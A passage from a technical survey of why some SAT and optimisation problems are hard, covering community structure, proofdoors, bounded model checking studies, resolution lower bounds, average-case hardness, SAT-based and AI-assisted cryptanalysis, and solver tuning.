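*On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves with a simple construction that high modularity does not guarantee that a formula is easy. The construction adds a new variable x to any formula, along with the clause "x or y or z" for every pair of other variables y and z. Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so they don't affect whether the formula has a solution, but they link every variable to every other. The construction then makes 100 copies of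 the result, each with its own variables. Together, the copies have a modularity of at least 0.99, and they have a solution exactly when the original formula does. SAT therefore remains NP-hard even for formulas with modularity very close to 1.

This is another worst-case result, so Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas with communities. The generator they used divides the variables into c communities of equal size. With probability p, the three variables of a clause come from a single community, and otherwise from three different ones. The expected modularity is at least p − 1/c, so 20 communities and p = 0.9 give at least 0.85. If the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables, n, and the number of communities grows more slowly than n^a for some fixed a below 1/10, almost all the unsatisfiable formulas require exponentially long resolution proofs. CDCL solvers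 therefore need exponential time on them.

They proved this by showing that these formulas have the same distribution as certain selections of clauses from a larger, ordinary random formula. As with Chvátal and Szemerédi's formulas, the hardness arises because any small set of clauses contains many different variables, which remains true of any selection of the clauses. The condition on the number of communities is strict, since the tenth root of a million is only about 4, but experiments suggested that the result also holds with many more communities.

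Mull and colleagues point out that community structure could still greatly reduce solving time without making its growth polynomial. Crawford and Auton's estimate for random formulas near the threshold, 2^(n/19.5), is nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ for 1,000 variables. If the formula consisted of ten entirely separate communities of 100 variables, the same estimate would give about 35 for each, or 350 in total.

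### How well the parameters predict running time

Zulkoski and colleagues compared these parameters on about 7,000 formulas, using the solver that won the main track of the 2016 competition. For each parameter, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the logarithm of the solving time from that parameter and the numbers of variables and clauses. The table gives each model's adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in this logarithm that the model accounts for. The *backbone* is the set of variables that have the same value in every solution.

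| Parameter in the model | Industrial | Crafted | From one testing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses only | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Weak backdoors | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Treewidth | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Communities | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| LSR backdoors | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Backbone | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Best combination of five features | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

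The industrial formulas come from many applications, and even the best combination of parameters explains only about 30 per cent of the variation in their solving times. Solving times are much more predictable for formulas from the single testing tool, but size alone accounts for most of that predictability. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers could compute some parameters for only some of the formulas. They computed treewidth for 1,181 of the 1,238 industrial formulas, but backbones for only 218.

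Li and colleagues got much better predictions by looking for communities within communities. They divided each formula's graph into communities, then kept dividing those communities until no further division increased the modularity. A model with 49 features, most of them describing this hierarchy, achieved an R² of 0.83 for the logarithm of solving time on 1,880 formulas. R² was lowest for cryptographic formulas, at 0.48. These figures exclude the hardest formulas, those the solver failed to finish within 5,000 seconds. Li and colleagues also used a more flexible kind of model than Zulkoski and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare.

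In artificial formulas generated with a chosen hierarchy of communities, enlarging the smallest communities from 15 to 20 variables raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000. Going from four levels to five raised it from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000. Some of the second increase may reflect the size of the formulas, since another level means many more communities at the bottom.

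Li and colleagues have not proved that a favourable hierarchy makes a formula easy. Proofs that a formula has no short resolution refutation generally rely on *expanders*, graphs in which every set of up to half the points has many links to the rest. The team proved that a graph contains no large expander if its hierarchy has few levels and all but the smaller communities have few links between their parts. Smaller expanders can remain, however, and the team also constructed formulas that have a seemingly favourable hierarchy but no resolution refutation of polynomial size.

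### Proofdoors

Treewidth and modularity depend only on which variables appear together, not on what the clauses imply. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, March 2026) proposes a parameter that takes both into account.

Suppose a circuit controls two traffic lights. The first light starts green and the second red, and at every step the circuit either keeps the colours or swaps them. Checking whether both lights can be green after 50 steps does not require trying all 2⁵⁰ sequences of keeping and swapping, because if the lights are not both green before a step, they are not both green after it. One can go through the steps in order and remember just one clause after each: "the first light is not green or the second light is not green". After the last step, this clause contradicts the requirement that both are green.

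A *proofdoor* divides an unsatisfiable formula into a chain of *chunks*, here one for each step, and passes a summary from each chunk to the next. Each summary is an *interpolant*, which means that it follows from the previous summary and the current chunk, contradicts the remaining chunks, and mentions only variables that occur both in the remaining chunks and in the chunks so far. Usually several interpolants are possible. For the traffic lights, "exactly one light is green" would also work, but it takes two clauses instead of one.

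Four numbers describe a proofdoor:

- c is the largest number of clauses in any interpolant.
- w is the largest pathwidth of any chunk. (This pathwidth comes from a slightly different graph, which has a point for every clause as well as every variable.)
- s is the largest number of clauses from the previous interpolant that any one clause of the next interpolant depends on. The last interpolant may also have at most s clauses.
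- k is the number of chunks.

In the traffic-light example, c and s are both 1, and w stays the same however many steps there are. Singh and colleagues proved that a formula with n variables and such a proofdoor has a resolution proof of size

O(n · 3^(w+s) · k · c).

If all the literals in a clause of an interpolant are false, the current chunk contradicts a set of at most s clauses from the previous interpolant. Adding those clauses to the chunk raises its pathwidth to at most w + s, so by an earlier theorem the combined formula has a refutation of size O(n · 3^(w+s)). Dropping the assumption that the literals are false turns this refutation into an equally large derivation of the clause. The other two factors in the bound are c, the maximum number of clauses in an interpolant, and k, the number of chunks.

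Singh and colleagues call a proofdoor *small* if c and k grow at most in proportion to n, and w and s at most in proportion to log n. The resolution proof then has polynomial size, because 3 raised to a constant multiple of log n is a fixed power of n. The actual values of w and s still matter, since the factor 3^(w+s) is 59,049 when they add up to 10 and more than 10⁴⁷ when they add up to 100.

The main example is a circuit that adds floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store most numbers with fractions. An engineer might want to check that the circuit gives the same result for a + b as for b + a. The formula describes two copies of the circuit, one with its inputs swapped, and requires their outputs to differ in at least one bit. The formula has large pathwidth, but each copy of the circuit works in stages: it compares the exponents, shifts the smaller number to line up the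 digits, adds, adjusts the result and rounds it.

The chunks follow these stages, and the interpolants equate certain wires in one copy with wires in the other. In the first stage, "the first exponent is larger" in one copy corresponds to "the second exponent is larger" in the other. Both copies therefore select the same larger exponent, shift by the same amount, and so on, one bit at a time, until the outputs agree. For numbers with n digit bits and m exponent bits, c and k are at most proportional to n + m, while w and s don't grow. The proof covers a simplified adder that accepts only ordinary positive numbers.

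The size of a proofdoor depends on how the formula is divided into chunks. One example is a formula stating that xy and yx differ for some n-bit whole numbers x and y. A natural division puts one multiplier in its own chunk after the rest of the formula, but every interpolant at that cut then has at least 2ⁿ clauses. Dividing both multipliers together, a few columns of digits at a time, gives a small proofdoor for the same formula.

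Finding a proofdoor is NP-hard. Even when the chunks are given, it is NP-hard to decide whether a formula has a proofdoor with particular values of c, w, s and k, because with a single chunk the question is whether the formula's pathwidth is at most w. But these are worst-case results, and a circuit often suggests a suitable division. A CDCL solver also doesn't have to compute a proofdoor explicitly, as long as it learns clauses that serve the same purpose. Singh and colleagues proved that, for any formula with a small proofdoor, an idealised solver has a run that refutes it in a polynomial number of conflicts. As in Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche's theorem, this solver is assumed to always make the right decisions.

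They also showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program that generates unsatisfiable formulas, whether those formulas have resolution proofs of polynomial size. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable. The link is a generator that produces trivial formulas while the given program runs, and formulas with only exponentially long proofs once it stops. Therefore, no computable parameter can separate all easy families of formulas from all hard ones.

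### A scaling study of 766 circuits

Two months later, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested the idea on bounded model checking (BMC). Vijay Ganesh is an author of both papers. They took 766 circuits from a hardware-verification benchmark and generated one formula for each depth K from 1 to 100, 76,600 in all. A formula of depth K encodes the question of whether the circuit can first reach a bad state at step K. The formulas from one circuit form a *family*, which let the researchers measure how solving time grows as essentially the same problem gets larger. They used the CDCL solver CaDiCaL with preprocessing, inprocessing and clause deletion turned off, then repeated the experiment without clause learning, using a DPLL solver.

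| Growth of solving time with formula size | Families with clause learning | Families without clause learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial, faster than linear | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclassified | 17 | 89 |

Clause learning nearly doubled the number of linear families, but 169 were linear without it, so propagation and backtracking are apparently enough for many circuits. Turning clause deletion back on left the label unchanged for 730 of the 766 families.

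The labels come from curve fitting. For each family, the researchers replaced each solving time with the longest time up to that depth, to remove dips, and then fitted a linear, a polynomial and an exponential curve. They added 0.05 to the linear curve's R², because a polynomial always fits at least as well as a straight line, and labelled the family by the curve with the highest R². Solving times for some families labelled linear may therefore grow slightly faster than linearly. Families with fewer than five data points before the time limit stayed unclassified, so they probably include some of the hardest.

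None of the older parameters that Zhang and colleagues checked separates the linear families from the exponential ones. Both have similar ratios of clauses to variables and high modularity. Zhang and colleagues also rule out treewidth, arguing that BMC formulas have small treewidth and that an algorithm based on it would take linear time on every family.

Singh and colleagues, on the other hand, give BMC formulas as an example of formulas with large width. The two papers are probably using different standards. Each step of a circuit shares variables only with the steps next to it, so bags large enough for one step suffice for any number of steps K. The width therefore depends on the circuit and stays small compared with the length of a very long formula. But if a circuit has 1,000 memory bits, the bags may need 1,000 variables or more, and an algorithm that has to consider 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings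 is useless.

Since the width doesn't grow with K, the earlier theorem about pathwidth implies that the shortest resolution proofs eventually grow at most linearly with K in every family, including those labeled exponential. The labels therefore describe how a particular solver behaves at the depths tested, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call them statistical. The constant factor in the linear bound may be astronomically large, so the bound is no help at a depth of 100. Because the width is bounded, every family also eventually has a small proofdoor in the formal sense, with the whole formula as a single chunk. Any real difference between the families must therefore lie in how large the interpolants are at practical depths and whether solvers find them.

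### Looking for proofdoors in solver runs

Zhang and colleagues measured this by treating each step of the circuit as a chunk and computing the interpolants between steps. The *strongest* interpolant contains everything the earlier steps imply about the shared variables, so it roughly describes the states the circuit can be in at that point. They also extracted other interpolants from proofs found by a separate program. As the depth increased, the size of the interpolants stayed below a constant on many linear families but grew exponentially on most exponential families.

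A CDCL solver is unlikely to learn exactly the clauses of an interpolant, so the researchers used a looser test, which is whether the solver has *absorbed* them. A solver has absorbed a clause if, whenever all but one of the clause's literals are false, unit propagation makes the last one true or reaches a contradiction. Adding the clause would then not let unit propagation derive anything more. A solver that absorbs the interpolants in order is in effect working through the circuit step by step.

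| Interpolants and families | Families tested | Fully absorbed in order | Not fully absorbed in order | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From proofs, linear | 242 | 102 | 31 | 109 |
| From proofs, exponential | 71 | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| Strongest, linear | 60 | 41 | 7 | 12 |
| Strongest, exponential | 28 | 3 | 1 | 24 |

The results for linear families fit the theory well. About 80 per cent of the tests that finished showed full absorption in order. The results for exponential families are much less clear, because most tests timed out. For the interpolants extracted from proofs, 7 of the 18 finished tests showed full absorption, about half the rate for linear families. For the strongest interpolants, only 4 tests finished, and 3 showed full absorption. The growth in interpolant size is therefore better evidence than absorption.

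The size measurements cover only part of the collection, because the researchers obtained the strongest interpolants for fewer than a fifth of the linear and exponential families and did not analyse the 268 polynomial families. They can't rule out that an exponential family has small interpolants they didn't compute, because checking every possible interpolant is infeasible. Interpolants may also be harder to compute for hard formulas. Zhang and colleagues reply that the size of the proofdoor plausibly makes both the formulas hard to solve and the interpolants hard to compute.

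The solving time for a circuit called 6s54 grows exponentially for odd depths and linearly for even ones, and the size of its proofdoor follows the same pattern. The circuit and the encoding are the same in both cases, so neither can be the cause. Nobody has yet explained why odd and even depths differ.

### Scrambled formulas

In their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues scrambled formulas from the linear families by shuffling the order of the clauses and of the literals within them, and occasionally swapping a variable with its negation. Solving time rose by 738 per cent on average. They could compute proofdoors at three or more depths for 184 of the scrambled families. Proofdoor size still grew linearly in 27.7 per cent of these families, but now grew exponentially in another 27.7 per cent. The rest fitted neither curve well.

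Shuffling the clauses doesn't change which variables share a clause, so treewidth and modularity stay the same and can't explain the slowdown. It also doesn't remove any small proofdoor, since the scrambled formula allows the same chunks and interpolants, apart from the exchanged signs. But the solver may no longer find them, because a BMC program normally writes out the circuit one step after another, and CaDiCaL's first choices of variables depend on the formula's ordering. Some of what makes these formulas easy therefore seems to lie in the way engineers write them down. Zhang and colleagues plan to use the circuit's structure more directly, by designing a CDCL solver for BMC that prioritizes the variables shared between neighbouring steps.

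## Problems on which hardness does bind

CDCL solvers fail on some problems however an engineer encodes them. The solver's rules of reasoning may be too weak to allow a short proof, or a short proof may exist that the solver can't find. Cryptographers design instances to be hard. Nearly every method has also failed on a few small problems from mathematics and logistics, although nobody designed them to be difficult.

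### Pigeons and holes

If four pigeons go into three holes, at least two must share a hole. To write this as a SAT problem, let p₁₂ mean that pigeon 1 is in hole 2, and so on for all twelve pairs of pigeon and hole. Four clauses, such as "p₁₁ or p₁₂ or p₁₃", put each pigeon in some hole. Another 18, such as "not-p₁₁ or not-p₂₁", stop any two pigeons from sharing a hole. Counting shows at once that the formula is unsatisfiable, and the same argument works for any n + 1 pigeons and n holes.

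DPLL can't use a counting argument to show that four pigeons won't fit in three holes with at most one pigeon per hole, so it has to search through placements. It puts pigeon 1 in hole 1 and pigeon 2 in hole 2, which leaves only hole 3 for both pigeons 3 and 4. It then moves pigeon 2 to hole 3, which leaves them only hole 2. After it tries the other holes for pigeon 1, it has reached six conflicts in all. With n holes and n + 1 pigeons, a solver that places the pigeons in order reaches 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n conflicts. For 20 holes, that is more than 2 × 10¹⁸.

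Clause learning allows a better proof, which goes through statements like these:

- Pigeon 1 or pigeon 2 is in a hole other than hole 1, because they can't share it. The same is true of holes 2 and 3.
- Pigeon 1, 2 or 3 is in hole 3. If pigeon 3 is in hole 1, for example, then one of the first two is in a hole other than hole 2, and it can't be in hole 1 either. The same is true of holes 1 and 2.
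- Pigeon 4 has nowhere to go, because one of the first three is in each hole.

Each statement is a single clause, but the proof needs one for every subset of the holes. Three holes have eight subsets, and 50 holes have more than 10¹⁵. Some of the clauses for 50 holes have 650 literals. The counting argument is short because it depends only on the number of holes, not on which ones they are.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) explains that the problem is essentially about counting, which is awkward to express in clauses, so any resolution proof must at some point use extremely long ones. A later version of the theorem, given in *Computing sparse Fourier sum of squares on finite abelian groups* (2022), states that the proof needs at least 2^(n/20) steps once n is large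 enough. This bound is weak for small n, but basic CDCL solvers already struggle with fewer than 20 holes.

Like pigeonhole formulas, random unsatisfiable formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs, but nobody knows a fast alternative to resolution for them. Several alternatives work for pigeonhole formulas. An integer-programming solver adds up the constraints, as in the example of the clashing exams. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability II* (2011) shows that a solver that can exploit the interchangeability of all pigeons and of all holes finds a polynomial-size proof, almost regardless of how it branches.

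Stephen Cook found another short proof, which introduces new variables. Suppose pigeon 4 flies away and whichever pigeon was in hole 3 moves into the vacated hole. Three pigeons now occupy two holes. The new variables describe this arrangement. For example, pigeon 1 is now in hole 2 if it was already there, or if it was in hole 3 and pigeon 4 was in hole 2. Repeating this step leaves two pigeons in one hole, which contradicts a single clause. The proof takes on the order of n⁴ clauses, and *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022) reduces this to n³. Resolution that may also define new variables is called *extended resolution*, and it helps a solver a great deal if the solver can guess which variables to define.

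### Short proofs that are hard to find

Even when a formula has a short resolution proof, finding one may be intractable. Atserias and Müller proved this in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) by turning any 3-SAT formula F into a new formula G. Roughly, G encodes the claim that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. G's variables describe every line of the supposed refutation, including which literals the line contains and which two earlier lines it comes from.

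If F has a satisfying assignment, the claim is false, and G has a short refutation. The assignment makes every clause of F true, and resolution only derives true clauses from true clauses. The refutation of G can therefore show line by line that each clause in the supposed refutation of F has a true literal, until it reaches the last line, which has no literals. If F has no satisfying assignment, G has no short refutation, though Atserias and Müller needed a more complicated version of G to prove this half. The shortest refutation of G is thus either polynomial in G's length or exponential in roughly the square root of that length.

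Suppose some program always found a refutation in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. To decide whether F is satisfiable, one could run the program on G and stop it after the time it would need if F were satisfiable. If it has found a refutation by then, F is satisfiable, and otherwise it isn't. So such a program exists only if P = NP. Atserias and Müller's theorem did not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, unlike an earlier result by Mertz and colleagues, which stopped applying when that hypothesis was disproved in October 2026.

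The theorem is about the worst case, and its proof uses formulas that describe proofs about other formulas, which chip designers do not need to solve. It also applies only to the search for resolution proofs. For every formula with a short resolution proof, a program might still find a reasonably short proof in some stronger system. Atserias and Müller cite a result that rules this out only if certain two-player games, called parity games, have no polynomial-time algorithm, and they add that such an algorithm might well exist.

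Stronger proof systems allow shorter proofs, but those proofs may be harder to find. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák showed that nobody can automate Extended Frege, which is as powerful as extended resolution, if RSA encryption is secure. *Constant-depth Frege*, whose lines can be formulas with a fixed number of alternating layers of "and" and "or", lies between resolution and Extended Frege in strength. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody knows whether automating this system is NP-hard for formulas made of clauses. The paper also shows that the basic version of Atserias and Müller's method can't settle the question, because constant-depth Frege has fairly short refutations of G, the formula the method builds from F, even for some unsatisfiable F. Telling from such a refutation whether F is satisfiable is NP-hard,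 at least under reductions that take slightly more than polynomial time.

### Average-case hardness and one-way functions

Cryptographers need more than NP-hardness. A bank that protects accounts with hard problems needs nearly every instance it generates to be hard, and it must also know the solutions.

*Average-case hardness* concerns instances drawn at random from a specified distribution. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains why defining it takes some care. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of n bits except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the average is about n² + 1. On a machine that needs the square of the number of steps, the one bad input takes 2²ⁿ steps and raises the average above 2ⁿ. Judged by its average running time, the same algorithm is therefore fast on one machine and slow on another.

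Levin proposed a better definition. An algorithm is *polynomial on average* if, for some constant c > 0, the probability that it takes more than T steps on a random input of size n is at most

(a polynomial in n) / Tᶜ.

Very slow inputs can still exist, but the slower they are, the rarer they must be. Finding one by random sampling therefore takes a long time.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces it, except with tiny probability. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Anyone can use such a function to create a hard problem with a known answer, by choosing a random x, publishing f(x) and asking for an input that produces it. Practically all of cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

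In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all compatible with what theorists could prove. He illustrated them with the story of the schoolteacher who asked the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. In Impagliazzo's version, the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge, so he has to find a problem that Gauss can't solve and then show the class the answer.

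| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly equivalent | Gauss solves any problem whose answer Grouse can check |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Hard problems exist, but Grouse needs a great deal of time to find one |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but there are no one-way functions | Gauss fails, but Grouse doesn't know the answer either |
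| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Grouse sets problems that he can solve and Gauss can't |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Grouse and a favourite pupil can agree on such a problem aloud, in front of Gauss |

P differs from NP in four of these worlds, but one-way functions exist in only two, so NP-hardness alone isn't enough for cryptography. As of October 2026, it was still unknown which of the worlds is ours, according to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026).

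Theorists would like to prove that P ≠ NP implies average-case hardness. The natural way is to show that a program for solving random instances could help to solve every instance, as researchers have done for the permanent. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that, under standard assumptions, this can't work for NP-complete problems if the proof fixes all its questions to the program in advance. A proof might still succeed if later questions depend on earlier answers, or if it examines the program's code. Researchers have made some progress in connecting the two kinds of hardness. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a 2023 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara that, if NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist exactly when it is NP-hard, under randomised reductions, to estimate a certain measure of how far data can be compressed.

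### Factoring and hash functions as SAT problems

RSA encryption uses the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor the product can break the encryption. Factoring is easy to write as a SAT problem, by describing a circuit that multiplies two numbers and fixing its output to the known product. For a product of 2,048 bits, a common size, long multiplication takes about a million single-bit products and a similar number of adders, so the formula has about three million variables. Solvers routinely handle industrial formulas of that size, but they are nowhere near solving this one.

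In 2022 Michele Mosca and Sebastian Verschoor found no evidence that translating factoring into SAT is a viable way to factor large numbers. Here again, a specialised method goes much further than a general one. The number field sieve exploits the arithmetic of whole numbers, but it also has limits. The largest RSA challenge number factored so far has 829 bits, and factoring it with the sieve in 2020 took about 2,700 core-years.

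Factoring is probably not NP-hard. SAT is at least as hard as factoring, but nobody has found a reduction from SAT to factoring, and a large quantum computer could factor in polynomial time. RSA therefore shows that a problem can be hard in practice without being known to be NP-hard.

SAT solvers have had more success with weakened hash functions. A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short code, and inverting it means finding data that produces a given code. In 2022 Oleg Zaikin used SAT solvers to invert 43 of the 48 steps of MD4, a hash function from 1990. The same approach later inverted 28 of the 64 steps of MD5, its successor from 1991. *SAT Solvers* reports that published attempts suggested SAT solvers do not break AES, the most widely used cipher, even though its circuit is highly structured. Designers choose each layer of such a circuit to mix up the output of the previous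 layers, so its modules have no small summaries like those that make an adder easy to solve chunk by chunk.

### AI systems and cryptanalysis

AI systems began to produce new attacks on cryptography in 2026. Some exploit errors in code, and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found several such errors in widely used cryptographic libraries. These errors endanger users, but they are not evidence about whether the underlying mathematical problems are hard.

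Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes weaknesses that the same model found in July in the algorithms themselves. One attack was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two years of expert review had not seriously weakened the scheme. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that reduced the expected number of operations needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. This took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional directions from a researcher who wasn't an expert on lattices. HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

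The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the original security, but it would also remove HAWK's main advantage, its efficiency. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considers it significant that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green thinks other public-key schemes may have similar weaknesses, because they need mathematical problems with convenient structure and few people have studied these problems closely.

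Ordinary ciphers have resisted attack better. The standard version of AES scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the model improved the best attack on a version with seven. Anthropic estimates that the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but nobody can carry it out because the victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) notes that the company's test recovered all 50 planted keys but skipped the two parts that need too much computation to run. The model also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack needed 2⁸⁶ operations, and the new one runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. A good idea can therefore make an infeasible computation easy, although so far only for weakened ciphers.

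An attacker may also be able to avoid the hard problem. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions. One was a commitment scheme, which should work like a sealed envelope, but its sender could open it to reveal any message. In each case the underlying hard problem stayed intact, and the fault was in how the designers had built on it.

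Rumours in late November that AI had broken the RSA encryption banks use were false, as Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* explains. Anthropic had published a quantum algorithm for problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two recent standards based on lattices. Its running time grows more slowly than that of earlier methods, but it is far slower at the key sizes in use. The attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT also helps only at sizes that nobody could write down. Anthropic's other papers raised its confidence in lattices with less structure, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

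None of these mathematical attacks threatens a cipher in current use. But the case for a cipher's security is mostly that many capable people have tried and failed to break it, and HAWK shows that two years of failed attempts by experts can be weak evidence.

### Small questions that stay open

Finding the Ramsey number R(5,5) is hard, though nobody designed the problem to be. Among any six people, there are always three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. R(5,5) is the smallest number of people that guarantees five who all know one another or five who are all strangers. Geoffrey Exoo showed in 1989 that 42 people aren't enough, and Vigleik Angeltveit and Brendan McKay proved in 2024 that 46 are. Mathematicians suspect that the answer is 43.

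To check this, one could use a SAT solver to search for an arrangement of 43 people without such a group. The formula needs 903 variables, one for each pair of people, and about 1.9 million clauses, two for each group of five. This is small by industrial standards, but any proof that no such arrangement exists would have to account for a vast number of overlapping groups. Relabelling the people also gives more than 10⁵² versions of every partial arrangement. Symmetry breaking removes many of these versions, but evidently not enough for a solver to settle the question.

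NP-hardness theorems don't explain why the Ramsey number R(5,5) is hard to find, because it is a single number, and a program that printed it would solve the problem immediately.

The *quadratic assignment problem* is NP-hard, and its instances become difficult to solve at small sizes. Suppose a hospital knows how many people walk between each pair of its 30 departments, and has to assign the departments to 30 rooms so that the total distance walked is as short as possible. A test instance of this size, published in 1968, remained unsolved until 2000, when a team solved it using about seven years of processor time, spread over a week on many computers. Another instance with 30 departments remained unsolved until about 2021. The travelling salesman problem is a special case of the quadratic assignment problem, yet solvers have found a provably shortest tour of 81,998 bars.

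Solvers do much better on tours because relaxations of tour problems give very tight bounds. In the hospital problem, the cost of putting a department in a room depends on where all the others go. A linear model must include nearly 400,000 pairs of placements, and its relaxation usually gives a bound well below the cost of the best layout. Branch and bound can then discard few branches, and nearly all the work goes into proving that a layout is the best.

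### Who chooses the instances

Most of the evidence that solvers do well comes from instances that people chose to give them. If people avoid problems they expect to be hopeless, the success rate overstates how easy problems are in general.

There are good reasons to expect engineered instances to be easier than the worst case. Lipton's *SAT Solvers* reports Suresh Venkatasubramanian's suggestion that a chip designer may keep revising a design until the solver can check it, so that designs the solver can't handle disappear. One reader of the post described something similar in chip layout, where engineers place components with the later wiring step in mind because finding the best wiring is NP-hard and a good placement makes it easier. Another pointed out that programmers usually have a simple reason for believing their program is correct, which suggests that a short proof exists.

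Paul Beame agreed in part, writing that correct designs are often easy to verify and that designs that cause real difficulty tend to contain bugs. But engineers have to find those bugs, so they can't give up on the hard cases. Selection is also incomplete, since solving time grew exponentially for about a fifth of the circuits in the scaling study.

Benchmark results also depend on how the instances were chosen. The best solver in the March 2026 tests solved 91 per cent of MIPLIB's benchmark set, but only about 70 per cent of the full collection counts as easy. The time limits and computers differ, but much of the gap probably arises because the maintainers chose the benchmark set in a way that favours instances some solver could already handle. The SAT Competition's organisers instead seek out challenging formulas. Cryptographers also select for difficulty by discarding schemes that somebody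 breaks, as happened to HAWK.

Selection can't explain all of the progress, because solvers have also improved on fixed collections, such as Bixby's set of problems from companies and universities and the 2018 edition of MIPLIB. Nobody could have adapted those problems to solvers that did not exist yet. But people had chosen to formulate them as integer programs, and presumably left out many that looked hopeless.

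Optimisation may also lead towards hard instances. Impagliazzo gives the example of a program that designs the smallest possible circuit for a task. In Heuristica, the program could quickly check most circuits, but it needs to check the smallest ones, which are rare and may be the ones that are hard to check. He also points out that problems often arise from the solutions to earlier ones. If solving each problem takes twice as long as reaching it did, and the first took an hour to think up, the whole process takes 59,049 hours for ten problems in a row, or nearly seven years. A solver's record on the problems engineers bring to it is a good guide to similar problems, but a poor guide to designs and plans that people have so far considered too difficult to attempt.

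## Solvers written by AI for one kind of problem

The best solver for one family of SAT formulas can be a poor choice for another. Until recently, writing a new solver for every family took too much work, so people chose among existing solvers or adjusted their settings. Language models have made new solvers much easier to write, and in 2026 researchers tried using them to write solvers for 189 families.

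### Choosing and tuning solvers

Suppose solver A takes 10 seconds on formulas from chip design and 1,000 seconds on timetables, while solver B takes 1,000 seconds on chip design and 10 on timetables. On an equal mix, each averages 505 seconds, but a program that always picks the faster one averages 10. SATzilla, which Lin Xu, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown developed in the 2000s, chooses a solver for each formula. It computes features of the formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables and the results of short test runs, uses them to predict how long each solver would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, although all the solvers it chose from already existed.

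Solvers also have settings, such as how often to restart, and a tuning program can look for the values that suit one family of formulas. It changes a setting, times the solver on sample formulas and keeps the change if the solver runs faster. In 2007 Hutter and colleagues tuned a solver called Spear this way, making it about 4.5 times as fast on formulas from hardware verification and more than 500 times as fast on those from software verification.

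The US Federal Communications Commission relied on a tuned solver for an auction that ran from March 2016 to March 2017. The commission paid television stations to give up their frequencies and sold those frequencies to mobile-phone companies. Stations that stayed on air had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with their neighbours. Deciding whether a set of stations fits is NP-hard, because it includes graph colouring as a special case.

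The price offered to each station fell from round to round. Before lowering it, the auctioneer had to know that the station could still get a channel if it refused the lower price and stayed on air. If the solver ran out of time, the auctioneer treated the answer as no and left the price unchanged. A timeout could therefore cost money but could not lead to an impossible channel plan.

Neil Newman, Alexandre Fréchette and Leyton-Brown built the solver, SATFC. They used automatic tuning to combine eight complementary search methods that ran in parallel, and added techniques specific to the auction, such as reusing answers to earlier, similar questions. In their simulations, SATFC answered more than 95 per cent of the questions within the short time allowed. The auction freed 14 channels and raised $19.8 billion, of which about $10 billion went to 175 stations.

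### Letting a language model change a solver

Tuning can only choose among options a programmer has already built in. AutoSAT and its successor AutoModSAT have a language model rewrite parts of a CDCL solver, such as the rule for choosing the next variable, for a particular family of problems. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) write in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that both start from a simplified solver and let the model change at most nine such parts.

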